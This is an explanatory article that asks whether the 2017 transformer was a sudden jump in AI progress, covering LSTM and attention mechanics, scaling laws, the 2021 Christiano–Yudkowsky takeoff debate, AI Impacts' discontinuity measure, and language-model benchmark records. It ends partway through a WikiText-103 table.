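# Was the Transformer a Sudden Jump in AI Progress? Measuring the Break and Estimating What Would Have Happened Without It

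## Recurrent networks, soft attention and the transformer

The transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences such as text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large AI systems now use some version of it. Until then, the standard tool for language was a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a gated memory forward. By 2017 researchers commonly combined LSTMs with soft attention, a learned weighted average over other positions in the sequence that lets a network draw on any of them directly.

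Forecasters disagree about how much the move from recurrent networks to the transformer mattered. Some treat it as a sharp break in AI progress, others as one step along a smooth curve, and some think LSTMs with soft attention would have led to similar progress. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what each design computes and how researchers compare their efficiency.

### Scoring predictions and translations

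Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to make that token more probable. The adjustment uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error.

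The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the average loss over the tokens of a passage in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a model gives the three actual tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39.

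Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and both depend on how the text is divided into tokens. A word with a loss of 4.6 nats has a perplexity of about 100. If the same word is split into two pieces with a loss of 2.3 nats each, the perplexity per piece is about 10, although the model has predicted the word no better. Vaswani and colleagues therefore warned readers not to compare their per-piece perplexities with per-word ones.

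A sentence has many acceptable translations, so researchers usually score a translation by its overlap with human reference translations. Papineni (2002) defined the BLEU score as the geometric average of four precisions, multiplied by a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Each precision is the share of the translation's word sequences of a given length, from one to four words, that also occur in a reference. In another paper that year, Papineni (2002) explained that matches on short sequences track whether a translation has the right content, while matches on long ones track its fluency. For example, precisions of 0.7, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 have a geometric average of 0.32. If the translation has 18 words and the reference has 20, the penalty is e^(1 − 20/18), or 0.89, and the score is about 0.29, which papers usually write as 29.

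BLEU can improve while perplexity gets worse. Vaswani and colleagues used label smoothing, a training technique that discourages a network from putting nearly all its probability on one token. On their development data, it worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 but raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8. We therefore cannot infer a gain on one measure from a gain on the other.

### One step of an LSTM

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a network built around a memory, with gates that control access to it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, so it sets how much of the signal passes, from none at 0 to all at 1. The network recomputes its gates at every step, and training determines how they respond to the input.

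At step t the network has three inputs: the current token as a vector (a list of numbers), xₜ, and the output hₜ₋₁ and memory mₜ₋₁ from the previous step. W and R are matrices of learned weights, σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh does the same for the range −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) set out the standard calculation in *LSTM*, shown here in slightly simplified form.

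| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | zₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + R₁hₜ₋₁) | New content that might enter the memory |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + R₂hₜ₋₁) | Share of the candidate that enters |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + R₃hₜ₋₁) | Share of the old memory that stays |
| Memory | mₜ = fₜ ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ | Old memory plus new content |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + R₄hₜ₋₁) | Share of the memory on show at this step |
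| Output | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(mₜ) | Result that goes to the next layer and the next step |

If a memory entry is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. With an output gate of 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains that the input gate lets the cell ignore irrelevant input, and the output gate lets it hold information that is not useful yet but may be later. The forget gate was added later to the 1997 design.

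By the mid-2010s, the LSTM design was settled. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM in 5,400 training runs with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, and found that none significantly improved on it.

The LSTM's main practical handicap is that every gate in the table uses hₜ₋₁, so the computer cannot begin step 5 until it has finished step 4. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the same holds for backpropagation, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence however much hardware is available. Graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, are fast because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. An LSTM can use this capacity by processing many texts in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues noted that memory limits how many long texts can be processed together.

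The step-by-step design also makes connections between distant words hard to learn, because information from the first word has to survive about a hundred memory updates to affect the hundredth word.

### Soft attention in the recurrent translator

Early neural translation systems paired two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into one vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector word by word. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had four words or forty, and translation quality fell as sentences grew longer.

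*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck. Its encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word j. It processes the sentence in both directions and joins the two results, so hⱼ carries information about the words before and after word j. Before producing word i of the translation, the decoder builds a summary of the source specific to that word in three operations.

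First it computes a score for each source word, which expresses how relevant that word is to the next word of the translation. The score depends on the decoder's previous state sᵢ₋₁ and on hⱼ:

eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

where v, W and U are learned weights. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The summary, or context vector, is the weighted sum of the source vectors:

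cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

For a worked case with invented numbers, take the English phrase "the black cat", which in French is "le chat noir". Let the source vectors have two entries each: (1, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "black" and (4, 1) for "cat". The decoder has produced "le" and is about to produce its second word. Suppose the scores are 0 for "the", 1 for "black" and 3 for "cat". Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80, and dividing by that total gives weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The context vector is

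0.04 × (1, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 2) + 0.84 × (4, 1) ≈ (3.42, 1.07)

which lies close to the vector for "cat", as it should when the next word is "chat". For the third word the decoder computes new scores. If they are 0, 3 and 1, the largest weight moves back to "black" and the context vector becomes (0.50, 1.80). French and English order the noun and adjective differently, and the weights absorb the difference without any rule about word order.

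The attention is "soft" because every source word receives some weight. This helps translation because the right word can depend on its neighbours. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the system has to consider "man" to choose the right article, and Bahdanau and colleagues found that theirs did. Soft attention also makes training possible. The weights change smoothly as the parameters change, so backpropagation can adjust the scoring along with the rest of the network without anyone specifying which words correspond.

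Attention raised the BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and the advantage was clearest on long sentences. The experiment used recurrent units similar to LSTMs but simpler, and Bahdanau and colleagues noted that LSTMs could be used instead.

Attention let any source word influence any translated word directly, which shortened the path between distant words. But the encoder still computed its vectors in order, and the decoder state sᵢ still depended on sᵢ₋₁, so neither could compute a step before finishing the previous one.

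### The transformer

Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but removed recurrence. They described attention in terms of vectors called queries, keys and values. A query represents the information required at one position, a key represents the information available at another, and a value is the content passed on from that other position. The network compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights and returns the weighted sum of the values. In the 2014 translator, the decoder state serves as the query, and each source vector serves as both key and value.

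With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, all keys in K and all values in V, the whole calculation is one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ holds the score of every query against every key. Each score is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. This replaces the small scoring network of the 2014 design and runs much faster because hardware and software for matrix multiplication are highly optimized. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one key, which leaves almost no gradient for backpropagation. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, counters this.

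In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. The network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get its query, key and value, and each position then gathers content from the others. Vaswani and colleagues found that, in a sentence containing the phrase "making … more difficult", many of the attention weights for "making" fell on "more difficult", several words later. Each attention layer in their network runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so one can capture grammatical structure while another links a pronoun to its noun.

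A transformer layer then sends each position's vector through a feed-forward network, which multiplies it by a learned matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. In the original base model, the vector grows from 512 entries to 2,048 and shrinks back to 512. The network applies the same calculation to each position separately, and information moves between positions only through attention.

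Each of these components has a residual connection, which adds the component's input to its output. The component therefore only has to learn a correction, and information can pass through a deep stack largely intact. A normalization step then keeps the numbers within a steady range. The original encoder and decoder each have six layers. Because nothing in this arrangement depends on word order, the model adds a pattern of numbers to each token's vector to mark the token's position.

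Because the transformer has no recurrence, each layer can process all positions in a text at the same time. The full text is already known during training, so the network can compute its predictions for every position in one pass. To keep the decoder from copying the answer, the network masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. An LSTM also makes a prediction at every position during training, but it has to work through the positions in order. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,000 consecutive steps, while a self-attention layer needs a small fixed number regardless of length. A finished transformer still generates new text one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it.

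A drawback of self-attention is that it compares every position with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the computation per layer as on the order of n²·d for self-attention and n·d² for a recurrent layer, where n is the number of positions and d here is the length of the vector at each position. By this count, with vectors of 512 entries, self-attention needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, and about ten times as much for a sequence of 5,000.

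Compared with the recurrent translators that used soft attention, the changes come to this:

- Kept: the encoder and decoder, the soft attention that links them, and word-by-word output from a softmax over the vocabulary.
- Removed: the recurrence, and with it the memory that passes from step to step.
- Added: self-attention as the main way of moving information within a sequence (earlier researchers had used it, mostly alongside recurrence), several heads per layer, position markers, and a uniform stack of attention and feed-forward layers with residual connections.

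"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported better translations than earlier models with less training compute. Most later language models dropped the encoder. The models that Kaplan and colleagues studied, for example, use only a decoder, which predicts the next token.

### Compute, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimated it for transformers as

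C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token on the way forward and four in backpropagation. A model with 100 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens thus needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Vaswani and colleagues instead estimated training compute from hardware use. Their larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight processors, and they assumed that each sustained 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This estimate can differ from a count of the operations the mathematics requires, because it includes time when a chip is partly idle unless the assumed rate allows for it. The difference matters when comparing with LSTMs because a network that uses parallel hardware poorly can take much longer to train than expected from its operation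 count.

More compute lowers the loss in a regular way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, gives the basic scaling law, which in the notation used here is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and a are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. The second term, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows, and the scaling exponent a determines how fast. On logarithmic axes, a plot of L − E against C is close to a straight line with slope −a. The textbook treats such a law as a local description of the range in which it was measured, and different settings can give different slopes.

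E is the irreducible loss. No model can predict text perfectly, because a sentence can often continue in several ways. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interpreted E as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face, and the reducible loss as the distance between the actual model and a perfect one. On this reading, E depends only on the dataset and should be the same for LSTMs and transformers. It is hard to estimate precisely because nobody has trained a model whose loss comes close to it on ordinary text.

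*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fits the law to small transformers, with E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and a = 0.093. The formula gives a loss of 4.70 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 4.16 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss.

With exponents this small, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, and researchers often prefer to express an improvement in terms of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this measure the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model reaches some level of performance with the new method on compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C. For example, if a new design reaches a certain loss with 10¹⁸ FLOP and the old one needs 5 × 10¹⁸,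 the gain is 5. Both methods have to use their compute as efficiently as possible, or the figure will partly measure poor tuning.

Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to training methods and architectures, counting one as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Gundlach and colleagues made the gain a function of compute, because a method can help large models more than small ones, which a single multiplier doesn't show.

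The scaling law shows when that happens. Let the old design have constants A₁ and a₁ and the new one A₂ and a₂, with the same E. They reach the same loss when A₁·C₁^(−a₁) = A₂·C₂^(−a₂), and the gain is then

C₁/C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) × C₁^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the improvement is scale-invariant, meaning the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.1 and A₁ is 20% larger than A₂, the old design always needs about six times as much compute. If the new design has the larger exponent, the improvement is scale-dependent and the gain grows with compute. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.1, every hundredfold increase in the old design's compute multiplies the gain by ten, so a test on small models would greatly understate the gain on large ones. If the old design stops improving before it reaches the target loss, no amount of compute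 will get it there and the gain is undefined.

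## Deciding what is being asked: the 2021 exchange and the questions inside it

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't show how large an improvement must be to count as a break in progress, or what would have happened if nobody had published the better design. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky faced both problems in September 2021, when they used the transformer as a test case in a long online conversation about the future of AI. Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Readers continued the argument in the comments on the published transcript.

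### Why the transformer came up

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or abruptly. Christiano expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on their debate, world output now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's gradual scenario involves very fast change. Yudkowsky doubted there would be such an intermediate stage.

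According to the essay, if AI arrives gradually, people will see the change coming and can test weaker systems before stronger ones exist, but many companies and governments will shape the outcome and nobody will control it. If AI arrives abruptly, there will be little warning, safety methods will have to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first such system may control what follows. Christiano leaned towards the gradual view but gave an abrupt arrival a probability of about 30%.

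Christiano's main argument came from the history of technology. When many people work on a valuable problem, they usually improve things in small steps, and a single new idea rarely puts anyone far ahead. A small group can still get lucky, but he thought this becomes less likely as a field grows. Yudkowsky thought that such trends were little help in predicting surprises. He argued that nobody could have predicted the Wright brothers' first aeroplane by studying earlier vehicles. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher in the conversation, replied on Christiano's behalf that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel, so a quantity that many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, would not have jumped.

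The transformer was a useful case for both of them because it was recent, it came from a small team, and the team tested it on machine translation, which companies already cared about.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky said about it

Christiano at first rejected the move from LSTMs to transformers as an example of a large jump, because he thought the effect was too small. He would be surprised, however, if an older method had stopped benefiting from scale and a clever idea had made scaling work again, and he would generally count such a case as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

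He also offered a numerical threshold, saying that as the field matured, he would be surprised by a clever innovation that helped more than quadrupling spending on compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded that threshold in the year it was published. Christiano guessed that it probably wouldn't have, then looked at the original translation results and interpreted them as compute savings of roughly 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French. Both are well above four, and he conceded that the transformer exceeded the threshold.

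He added that gains this large still surprised him and were evidence against his view of AI progress. But he kept his general prediction. He considered the transformer one data point among many, and a much smaller advance than AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012. He expected later advances by small teams to be smaller still, while Yudkowsky expected more wins as big as the transformer.

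They also discussed two ways to show that a new method is better. A team can match the old method's best result with a tenth of the compute, or it can reach a result that the old method can't reach even with ten times the compute. Both men found the first more impressive. The second is easier because researchers have tuned the old method for the scale they normally use. Christiano thought that people who scale a method far beyond its previous limit can usually find many techniques to make it work there. The old method may therefore fail at ten times the usual compute because no one has done that engineering yet.

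This matters for Yudkowsky's strongest claim about the transformer. He suggested that the best older methods would probably have failed or stopped improving if researchers had tried to scale them to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 transformer language model. Christiano replied that almost any method developed at one scale works badly at a much larger one, compared with a method that people keep adjusting as they scale it up. An untuned LSTM that stopped improving would fit both accounts, so telling them apart requires tuning the LSTM with effort comparable to that spent on the transformer.

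Finally, they disagreed about whether the history contains large insights at all. Christiano said the transformer's intellectual history was a lot like "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". When he asked whether the transformer was a big insight, Yudkowsky found it hard to say. Yudkowsky's example of a big insight was learning how to train deep networks without their signals growing out of control or dying away. Christiano saw that as an accumulation of smaller ideas from different places, including residual connections and normalization. Yudkowsky agreed that many of these inventions had not produced large jumps in capability as soon as they appeared, with the transformer as a possible exception.

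A design can consist almost entirely of familiar parts and still be far more efficient than its predecessors, so the number of ideas that went into the transformer has no direct bearing on how much it improved performance. The history of those ideas matters more for estimating how soon somebody else would have found the design.

### The argument in the comments

A commenter, apparently the writer Gwern Branwen, asked why the transformer didn't count as a large jump. Branwen argued that hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and that published scaling curves suggested LSTMs gained little beyond that size. Branwen also argued that training a recurrent network as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might be impossible, and would cost much more if it were possible.

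Christiano answered that a gap of this kind would not make advanced AI arrive abruptly. That would take something more extreme. He agreed that takeoff would be abrupt if, for example, existing methods stopped improving at 10²⁵ FLOP when researchers already had 10³⁰ FLOP available, and a new idea then made training more than ten times as efficient. But he didn't think the transformer resembled this case. Spending on AI had been growing quickly from a tiny base, so in 2017 there was a lot of room to scale up. He expected much less room by the time AI became transformative, because companies would already be spending heavily.

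Branwen thought the transformer did resemble it. Recurrent networks were more than a tweak or two away from transformers, and they could not make good use of the compute that later went into transformers. On this argument, the longer the field went without the transformer, the more unused compute would have built up, and the larger the eventual jump would have been.

Branwen then described a world without transformers. In it, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent counterpart of GPT-3, sees that it is not working, and gives up. Recurrent networks stay below 100 million parameters, and language modelling becomes a mature technology, like aviation, which never produced the personal hypersonic aircraft that people in the 1950s had extrapolated from earlier gains in speed. Branwen said we know that "nothing" would have happened without transformers. His evidence was that no recurrent network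 had appeared that kept the trend going.

Christiano replied that the outcome depends on what other researchers would have done and how well it would have worked, which nobody can observe "by simply looking". LSTMs with soft attention were already popular by the time researchers developed the transformer. He asked which alternative world Branwen had in mind, perhaps one where soft attention never caught on after 2014, or one where it was widely used but nobody thought of self-attention. He might agree that progress would have stalled in some of these worlds, but he had little interest in ones he found implausible.

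Christiano's objection is sound but incomplete. After 2017, researchers who wanted better language models had a strong reason to work on transformers, so the absence of large recurrent models partly reflects where they put their effort. Without the transformer, the same people and money would have gone elsewhere. But this doesn't show that those efforts would have succeeded, and Christiano gave no estimate of how long an alternative would have taken.

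Another reader had understood Branwen to believe that most differences between designs disappear at large scale and that recurrent networks might have held up with minor changes, and asked whether that position had changed. The two positions can be compatible, because an LSTM could have a defect that blocks scaling but is easy to fix once somebody looks for it.

### Four separate questions

The participants often answered different questions. Christiano's first rejection was about the size of the improvement, while Branwen was mostly concerned with whether LSTMs could use more compute and what would have happened without an alternative. The exchange contains four questions, and each requires a different comparison.

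| Question | Comparison | Where it arose in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a jump in level? | The new result against the date when the earlier trend would have reached it | Christiano's view that the effect was too small, and his later concession |
| Was there a change in rate? | The speed of progress before and after | A related discussion of how new ideas affect trends |
| Did the transformer remove a ceiling on scaling? | How far each design keeps improving as compute grows | Yudkowsky's claim that older methods would stall at the size of GPT-1 |
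| What was its counterfactual contribution? | Actual history against the likely history without the 2017 publication | Branwen's "nothing" and Christiano's reply |

A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to another. Branwen inferred a complete halt in progress from a ceiling on LSTMs, which follows only if nobody would have found another way past the ceiling. Christiano's concession about the translation results likewise leaves open whether the transformer changed the long-run speed of progress.

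### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to measure a jump in level. AI Impacts is a research group that collected historical cases of sudden technological progress to learn whether AI might advance in the same way. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

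discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

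The result depends heavily on the choice of earlier trend. In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless another shape is very clear. It takes the average rate between the first and last points of the period it considers relevant, and when progress speeds up, it usually recognizes a new trend only at the third point. Because sparse or erratic data can produce spurious jumps, it also judges which discontinuities are clear departures from an established trend and calls those robust.

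The SS Great Eastern, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, shows how much the choice of trend matters. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the warship data better.

Christiano ranked AlexNet well above the transformer, but when AI Impacts compared its error rate with the previous two years of competition results, it found a discontinuity below the ten-year threshold. Two years is a short baseline, but the case shows that an advance can reshape a field without reaching that threshold.

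The threshold is harder to reach in a fast-moving field. Suppose the compute needed for a given translation quality had been halving every year. A tenfold saving would be worth 3.3 years of progress and a hundredfold saving 6.6 years. If the last record was a year old, the discontinuities would be 2.3 and 5.6 years, so even a hundredfold saving, the larger of Christiano's two figures, would fall short. If each halving had taken three years, the same savings would give discontinuities of about 9 and 19 years.

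A commenter on the wider debate made a similar point about an imaginary secret AI project costing 10,000 times as much as the largest known ones. At the rate training compute was then growing, the project would have been just under four years ahead of the trend, yet most people would call it a shock. Expressing a jump in years of earlier progress measures how far a forecast based on the trend would have missed, which may be a poor guide to how much the world changes.

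AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, and it identified ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. It chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a fair estimate for technology in general.

### New ideas and the slope of progress

In a related discussion with Christiano, a commenter argued that qualitatively new ideas, as distinct from incremental improvements to existing technology, tend to change the rate of progress more than the level. Turning a new idea into a working product takes a lot of detailed work, so the first version is often only slightly better than the best existing system. The larger gains come as people develop the idea. A graph of the best results would then bend at the time of the invention, without a vertical step.

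If this is right, a forecaster who looks only for jumps in level will miss most important inventions. Extrapolating across such a bend also gives poor predictions, even though the curve has no gap.

Christiano agreed with part of this but thought that new technologies usually begin worse than the ones they replace. In a large field, people notice a promising new technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the older one. Both improve smoothly, so observers can estimate when the new one will move ahead. Another commenter doubted that new ideas change the rate of progress very often. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades because engineers kept replacing exhausted techniques with new ones. Each technique was a real innovation, but the growth rate stayed roughly constant.

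History has examples of more than one of these patterns. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year shortly before the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 miles per hour each year after it. The first jet car did not itself produce a ten-year discontinuity, although some later jet cars did when AI Impacts divided the record into several linear trends. This pattern is close to the bend that the commenter described. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at low temperatures, showed both a jump and a bend. One material discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum operating temperature, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

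Jumps in a trend may often coincide with changes in its rate of progress. In a summary of its findings, AI Impacts counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The group described this as a quick observation that needs checking. Its choice of cases may also exaggerate the link, because it was looking for discontinuities. Still, the pattern gives forecasters a reason to examine the rate after a jump rather than assume the old pace will resume.

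### A ceiling can disappear without a visible break

A new design can be essential to progress without causing a break in the trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a comment on the debate in which Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for testing language models. Branwen replied that such a trend consists of stacked sigmoids, S-shaped curves that each rise quickly and then flatten, so it continues only if a new curve starts when the old one flattens. On this view, a straight line through 2017 could mean that the transformer added little, or that it arrived just as improvement from LSTMs was slowing.

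AI Impacts' measure can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares a new result with the continuation of the old trend. AI Impacts notes that if a technology makes no progress for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. An invention that restarts progress in a stalled field can therefore get the same score as one that changes nothing.

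An invented example shows how much the four answers can differ. Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by two points a year and now stands at 40. The old design can't score above 42 however much compute it gets, though nobody knows this yet. A year later a new design scores 43, and scores then keep rising by two points a year. The table compares this history with two possible worlds without the new design, one where nobody finds a replacement and one where a different team publishes a similar design two years later.

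| Years from now | Actual history | No replacement | Similar design two years later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 43 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 47 | 42 | 43 |
| 10 | 61 | 42 | 57 |

There is almost no jump in level. The new design gains three points in one year, which equals 1.5 years of earlier progress, so it is half a year ahead of the trend. The rate stays at two points a year. But the new design has removed a ceiling, and its counterfactual contribution after ten years is 19 points if nobody else would have developed a substitute, or four points if another team would have developed one two years later. The historical scores are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which contribution is right.

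A discontinuity can also have a small counterfactual effect. If the new design had scored 64 in its first year, it would have been 11 years ahead of the trend, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. But if another team had been going to publish the same design a month later, the design's counterfactual contribution would have been only a month of progress.

The choice of measure complicates all four questions. Branwen objected that perplexity on the Penn Treebank is a poor measure of what a model can do, because a small, predictable improvement might make a useless system useful, and nobody knew in advance where those thresholds lay. Yudkowsky added that after a sudden change, people can always find some smooth curve beneath it. Christiano answered that he was willing to predict gradual progress in more practical quantities too, such as the money people pay for AI systems or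 the jobs those systems do, and that his critics should name the quantity they cared about. A claim that the transformer was a break therefore needs to specify a measure.

Opinion on the ceiling has moved towards Branwen and Yudkowsky since 2021. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a more recent overview that draws on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, describes replacing LSTMs with Transformers as a huge improvement that grows with scale. This would resolve much of Christiano's original doubt about the size of the effect, but it doesn't answer his question about what would have happened without the Transformer.

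That question has a narrower range of plausible answers than the 2021 comments suggest. Removing soft attention would change the history from 2014 onwards, but an estimate of the 2017 publication's contribution alone should start with the methods researchers already had. They might have kept improving LSTMs with soft attention for years, or another team might soon have tried removing the recurrence.

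## Checking language-model records for a break in 2017

Researchers have reported scores on the same language benchmarks for years, so we can look for a jump in level or a change in rate. To do this, we choose a measure, fit the trend from before the transformer, calculate how many years of progress on that trend the new result represents, and compare the rate of progress before and after. Two benchmarks suit this test. Penn Treebank is a small collection of newspaper text that researchers were using well before 2014. WikiText-103 is a much larger collection of Wikipedia articles and dates from 2016.

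### Penn Treebank

Researchers score both benchmarks by perplexity, but a forecaster still has to choose between a linear and a log scale. A fall from 48 to 38 and a fall from 28 to 18 are both ten points, yet the first lowers the loss by 0.23 nats and the second by 0.44. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a straight line on a log scale means the loss falls by the same amount each year. Training minimizes the loss directly, which makes the log scale the more natural choice.

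These are some of the record perplexities for single models on Penn Treebank:

| Date | Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---:|
| September 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 |
| December 2015 | LSTM with a revised form of dropout | 73.4 |
| Late 2016 | Recurrent network designed by automated search | 64.0 |
| Mid-2017 | LSTM with several kinds of regularization | 57.3 |
| November 2017 | The same LSTM with a richer output layer | 54.4 |

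The first result comes from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014), which showed how to apply dropout to LSTMs. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the text. Their best LSTM without dropout scored 114.5 and had only 200 units per layer, because larger ones overfitted. Dropout let them use 1,500. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) improved the method and lowered the record to 73.4. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) lists the next two results and adds the last one.

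Perplexity fell by about 11% a year over the whole period, but the pace increased from about 5% a year until December 2015 to about 14% a year after that. By the end of 2016 the record was more than a year and a half ahead of the 2014–15 trend.

Every model in the table is recurrent, yet the rate of progress on Penn Treebank nearly tripled around 2016. A bend in such a curve near 2017 therefore needn't be due to the transformer. A smooth curve through 2017 wouldn't show that the transformer made little difference either, because the curve tracks only recurrent models. Recurrent networks were still the usual choice on Penn Treebank in 2019. *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) both used LSTMs for it. For WikiText-103, they used Transformer-XL, a transformer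 that carries information forward from one block of text to the next.

The small size of the dataset probably explains much of this. Penn Treebank has only about 929,000 training words, and most of the progress in the table came from better ways to avoid overfitting. A design that makes good use of more data and compute has little advantage on a dataset this small.

The trend also depends on which results are included. Zaremba and colleagues reached 68.7 in 2014 by averaging 38 LSTMs, and no single model beat that until 2016. Yang and colleagues reached 47.7 with dynamic evaluation, which lets a model keep learning from the test text as it reads. At the average pace since 2014, the difference between 54.4 and 47.7 equals more than a year of progress. Older results are even harder to compare. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) cites a perplexity of 141 for a model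 based on counts of five-word sequences and 123.2 for a recurrent network with dynamic evaluation. Yang and colleagues list 92.0 from 2012 for a recurrent network combined with several other methods.

### WikiText-103

WikiText-103 has about 103 million training words, roughly 110 times as many as Penn Treebank. Here the transformer did take the record, and by a wide margin:

| Date | Model | Perplexity |
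|---|---|---:|
| December 2016 | Convolutional network with gates | 37.2 |
| March 2018 | Simplified recurrent network | 33.0 |
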